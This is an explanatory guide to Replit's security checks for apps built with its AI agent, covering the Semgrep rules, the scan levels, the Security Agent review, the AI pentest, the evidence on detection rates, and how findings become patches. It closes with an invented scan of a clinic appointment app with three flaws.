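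Semgrep parses the file into a tree that shows how the pieces of code fit together, then looks for parts of the tree that match a pattern. A simplified rule for this flaw would be:

```
$DB.query("..." + $INPUT)
```

The names with dollar signs match anything, and `"..."` matches any piece of text. The rule therefore catches every database query made by joining text to a value, whatever the variables are called. It also raises false alarms, for example when the value is a number the server calculated. A more precise rule would check whether the value came from a visitor.

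The usual fix passes `req.query.id` separately from the command, as the queries in the previous section did with the record number. This removes the injection flaw, and the rule no longer matches the line, but any logged-in patient can still read any record. The same line would be correct on a page for doctors, who may open every record, and the line doesn't show which page it serves or what the clinic allows. A programmer could write a rule for this one app, but Replit can't supply a general rule that works for every app.

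### The checks in order of use

Replit now runs some checks automatically. Users start the others in Security Center, which is in the project's Tools pane and also lists the findings.

| Check | What it examines | What it can miss | Time | Plan or charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While Agent builds | Files Agent has changed | Flaws in other files; the app's access rules | Part of Agent's task | No separate charge listed |
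| Automatic dependency scan | Packages, compared with public vulnerability records | The app's own code; flaws nobody has reported | Runs by itself | Free |
| Publish check | The project, before it goes live | Flaws that need a full review | Part of publishing | No separate charge listed |
| Level 1 | Dependencies and packages | The same as the automatic dependency scan | No duration listed | Free |
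| Level 2 | The whole codebase | Problems that appear only when the app runs | A few minutes, up to 15 for larger projects | Paid plans |
| Level 3 | Everything in Levels 1 and 2, plus the running preview | Pages behind many kinds of login | At least as long as Level 2 | Probably paid plans, since it includes Level 2's review |

Replit introduced the check during building in August 2026. It uses Semgrep to search the files Agent changes for risky patterns and hardcoded secrets, so Agent can deal with likely problems before finishing the task. The results don't appear as a separate report in Security Center, so the receptionist may never hear about a problem that Agent found and fixed.

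Automatic dependency scans continue after the app is finished. Replit compares each newly disclosed CVE with the packages in every project, so the owner doesn't have to start another scan. The scans cover packages for Node.js (which runs JavaScript on servers), Python, Go, Rust, PHP and Ruby. Automatic repairs currently focus on Node.js packages.

A package can also be malicious from the start, or become malicious when an attacker takes over its maintainer's account. Public vulnerability records may not list such a package until after people have installed it. In September 2025, after attacks on packages in npm, the main JavaScript registry, Replit began detecting malicious files and blocking attempts by compromised packages to send data out of a project.

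Sources differ on how much Level 1 covers. According to Replit's documentation, the free checks cover dependencies and packages. Plushcap's *Black-box pen tests on Replit*, a summary of a company blog post, also lists static analysis under Level 1. For a user on the free Starter plan, a clean Level 1 result may therefore not mean that the app's own code was examined.

Replit's guides to Levels 2 and 3 don't list a price per scan. Replit bills its AI features by usage and gives Core and Pro subscribers monthly credits. A launch post that Masad shared also offered $5 in credits for trying the new review. This suggests that the scans use up credits. The receptionist can check her usage in Settings after the first scan.

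### How a Level 2 review works

Level 2 uses Security Agent, an AI reviewer that Replit launched in April 2026. It is separate from the Replit Agent that builds the app. To explain the design, Masad said that AI alone is "too noisy" and that static analysis alone misses context.

The receptionist opens Security Center, selects "Run scan with Agent" and can add some context before starting. Replit describes five steps, which would go roughly like this for the clinic:

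1. **Map the app.** Security Agent lists the routes, the other places where data enters and the paths the data then takes. The list should include the page that shows a record and the route that sends reminders.
2. **Build a threat model.** This is an account of what an attacker might want from the app and how they might get it, such as reading patients' records or sending texts at the clinic's expense.
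3. **Run static analysis.** Semgrep looks for dangerous code patterns. HoundDog.ai, a privacy scanner, looks for personal data going where it shouldn't, such as a patient's name in the server's log.
4. **Judge the findings in context.** A language model decides which findings an attacker could really exploit in this app. It might drop an alert about a joined-up database query if no visitor can influence the value.
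5. **Report.** Security Center groups what remains by severity.

The first, second and fourth steps let the model find an authorization flaw that no general Semgrep rule would match. It can detect that the record page checks whether someone has logged in but not whether the record belongs to that patient. It still has to infer the clinic's rules from the code, and the code may be wrong.

The context box is therefore the most useful part of the form for someone who can't program. The receptionist could write: "Patients may see only their own records. Receptionists may see appointment times but not doctors' notes. Only staff may send reminders." Security Agent can then compare the code with these rules.

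In the fourth step, the model may also dismiss a warning about a real problem while filtering out false alarms. The scan runs on Replit's infrastructure, and the company says it doesn't send code or data to Semgrep or HoundDog.ai.

### How the Level 3 test works

In August 2026 Replit added Level 3, labeled "AI pentest" in the menu. It runs a Level 2 review and a black-box test at the same time. The black-box test probes the running app from outside without using its source code.

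The tester starts with only the app's web address, according to *When the Fix Is Another Agent* (2026), a post by Hyrax, which sells checks on AI-written code. It explores the app while recording the requests that the pages send, which can reveal routes that have no button. It then tries to misuse what it found, first as a visitor without an account and then as a logged-in user.

Replit describes the second pass only for apps that use Clerk Auth, a ready-made login system from an outside company. Replit creates a test user for these apps and signs in as that user. If it needs to check whether one user can reach another's data, it creates a second test user. This automates the two-patient test from the previous section.

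If Agent wrote the clinic's login from scratch, the receptionist should expect only the anonymous pass. It could find a record page that opens without a login, but not what one logged-in patient can do to another's data. She can ask Agent which login system the app uses and, if the clinic hasn't started using the app yet, could have Agent switch it to Clerk Auth. Even then, testing with two ordinary patient accounts wouldn't show whether a receptionist can open a doctor's notes, so she would have to test staff roles herself.

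According to Replit's documentation, the feature tests the live preview. Hyrax and Plushcap both say the tester works on a private copy, though Hyrax also describes the feature as testing published apps. A clean result therefore doesn't show that the published app has the right access setting or is running the latest code. If the copy can use the project's development keys, testing the reminder route might send real text messages, which is another reason to give the project a test key with a small allowance.

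### How well the scans work

Replit has published examples and one small comparison, but no detection rate for its current scans. There also appear to be no independent tests of the scans.

The comparison dates from January 2026, before Security Agent. Dawei Feng of Replit tested the company's rule-based scanner against the AI-only scans of two competing platforms, running each scan ten times on identical code. Sowers (2026), in *Why AI Can't Audit Its Own Code, and What Should*, gives the results for four problems:

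- **Cross-site scripting.** Replit's scanner found the flaw. One competitor found it when the prompt mentioned this kind of attack, though not in every run, and the other missed it.
- **A key stored in a variable.** Replit's scanner and one competitor found it.
- **A key in the text of a page.** Only Replit's scanner found it.
- **A package with a known flaw.** Only Replit's scanner found it.

The last result is the easiest to explain, because a dependency scanner looks up the installed version in a list of known vulnerabilities, and the AI-only scans had no live list to check. The comparison also shows an advantage of fixed rules, which give the same answer each time, although this means a rule that misses a flaw will keep missing it.

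Replit produced these results itself and sells the combined approach its paper recommends. It describes the paper as an informal case study. Ten runs on one vulnerable package show whether a scanner is consistent about that package, but not what share of all vulnerable packages it would find. None of the four problems was an authorization flaw, for which Replit considers fixed rules weak and AI reasoning more useful. Sowers also has a commercial interest, since he works for Pixee, which sells tools that sort and fix scanners' findings.

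For Level 3, Replit offers individual cases, which Hyrax repeats. In one, the source-code review found that an app still accepted a login session after revoking it, and the outside test found an administrator's dashboard that had a guessable address and required no login. In a multiplayer game, the source-code review missed a route that an attacker could flood to crash matches, but the outside test found it. These cases are good reasons to run both tests, but Replit picked them, and they don't show how often either test succeeds.

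Evidence on false alarms is also indirect. Plushcap's *Meet Replit Security Agent* mentions up to 93.3% accuracy in filtering them out, but that figure comes from studies Replit cited, not from a test of Security Agent. In a similar experiment outside Replit, adding GPT-4 to Semgrep reduced false alarms from 225 to 20, according to Knowledge Space (2026). The method is promising, but Replit's version may perform better or worse.

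Lushbinary, a software company with a guide to Security Agent, warns that scans may miss complex authorization bugs. Replit says, "A scan is not a complete security review," and tells users to combine scans with code review, tests and checks of the running app. The clinic can therefore learn less from a clean report than from a serious finding, which gives it something definite to fix, because it can't tell from a clean report how much the scan missed.

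### From a finding to a fix

A scan doesn't make the published app safer until someone acts on the results, and several settings affect whether that happens.

**Blocking publication.** If "Block publishing of critical vulnerabilities" is on, a critical finding from the publish check stops the app from going live until the user resolves or dismisses it. If the setting is off, the app goes live and the finding stays in Security Center. Enterprise organizations can require the setting for every app. The receptionist should turn it on, although it doesn't block publication over findings that Replit rates below critical.

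**Dismissing findings.** Users can get past the block with one click on "dismiss", and may be tempted to do so when a warning is hard to understand. Replit advises dismissing only findings that the user understands and accepts. The receptionist can ask Agent what a stranger could do with the flaw, and dismiss the finding only if she understands the answer and the risk is acceptable for her clinic. Users have also been able to hide findings since June 2025 (Replit, 2025), so anyone taking over a project should look for hidden ones.

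**Auto-Protect** prepares patches for newly disclosed flaws in dependencies. When Replit launched it in April 2026, the company said apps could be patched "within minutes" of a flaw becoming public. That depends on two settings, both off by default. A workspace admin has to choose the minimum severity at which Agent prepares a patch, under Advanced in Settings. Each user who wants emails has to choose a minimum severity under Personalization. Auto-Protect covers only CVEs in dependencies, so it won't repair the clinic's authorization rules. Replit bills its patches like other Agent work.

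**Reviewing the patch.** Agent's patch stays pending until someone applies it. Approving it automatically is risky because AI-written patches can be defective. Hyrax describes research by the password manager company 1Password in which two AI models wrote patches for six newly disclosed flaws. The researchers graded 6,080 patches and found defects in 53.9% of those that needed complex changes to a program's logic. Updating a package to a repaired version is usually simpler, so the figure is more relevant to authorization fixes than to Auto-Protect. A receptionist who can't review code can still try the app's main functions, rerun the scan and repeat any test that first showed the problem.

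An applied patch, like any other change to the project, reaches visitors only when the owner republishes the app. Until then, Security Center marks the flaw as pending republish.

A second scan may list problems that weren't in the first. Replit says more issues can appear in larger projects after the most serious ones are fixed, so new findings don't necessarily mean that Agent's repairs broke something.

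### What Replit repairs by itself

Replit can fix some flaws centrally because it runs the systems that published apps depend on. Within one week in October 2026, researchers disclosed several serious flaws in widely used software, and Replit's response shows how much it can fix this way.

Some of the flaws were in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Chávez (2026) says in *Replit’s Architecture Behind Secure Agent Work*, the company's own account, that the barriers already separating customers' apps prevented anyone from exploiting the flaws.

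Another problem involved eMudhra, which issues the certificates browsers and servers use to confirm a website's identity. The company had used guessable private keys, so an attacker who could intercept traffic could impersonate any site. Kennedy reports that Replit stopped trusting eMudhra's certificates and applied the fix automatically to 95% of published apps. Owners of Python apps still had to republish to get updated tools.

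Node.js had a flaw that could let an attacker run their own code on the server. Replit added firewall rules to block malicious requests and made a repaired version available, but apps received that version only when their owners republished. The firewall checks incoming requests but not replies from other services. The clinic's app receives such a reply each time it asks the text-message provider to send a reminder, so if it runs on Node.js, the receptionist would need to republish it. Replit took similar steps for flaws in PHP, a programming language, and recommended that owners republish those apps too.

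The receptionist should make sure Replit's notices about republishing reach an inbox that someone reads, especially if a departed colleague set up the account.

### An invented scan of the clinic's app

Suppose the receptionist has opened the appointment book to patients and runs a Level 3 scan. The app has three flaws.

The first is the text-message key `demo-4f9a27`, which Agent wrote into a server file. The check during building should have caught it, and the publish check or the Level 2 review could still do so. All three could miss it, because secret scanners look for known formats, random-looking strings and variable names that suggest a secret, and this key is short and has an unfamiliar format. If a scan does report it, the receptionist should assume the key has leaked, and revoke and replace it as well as accepting Agent's fix.

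The second flaw is an outdated package. The app uses version 5.17.0 of `@tanstack/react-query-next-experimental`, which has a cross-site scripting flaw listed as CVE-2024-24558. (Feng used this package in his comparison.) The automatic dependency scan should find the flaw, since it only has to compare version numbers. Version 5.18.0 fixed the flaw, so the receptionist has Agent update the package, checks that the calendar still works and republishes. If the scan missed the flaw, she should contact Replit's support, because missing a publicly listed flaw would suggest that the scan isn't working properly.

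The third flaw lets a patient open another patient's record by changing the number in the web address. Semgrep's general rules won't match it. The Level 2 review may find it, especially if the receptionist described the clinic's access rules in the context box. The outside test may also find it if the app uses Clerk Auth. If both miss it, she can still find it with her two invented patients.

This is also the most urgent flaw, whatever its severity rating in the report, because any patient could already be reading other people's records. She should unpublish the app until Agent has fixed it. She should tell Agent to make the server check, everywhere in the app, that a record belongs to the logged-in patient before showing, changing or deleting it. Fixing only the record page might leave the same data available through another route, such as one that downloads a record as a file.

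She then reruns the Level 3 scan and repeats the two-patient test in the preview. After republishing, she repeats the test on the live app, because the scan didn't cover the live version.
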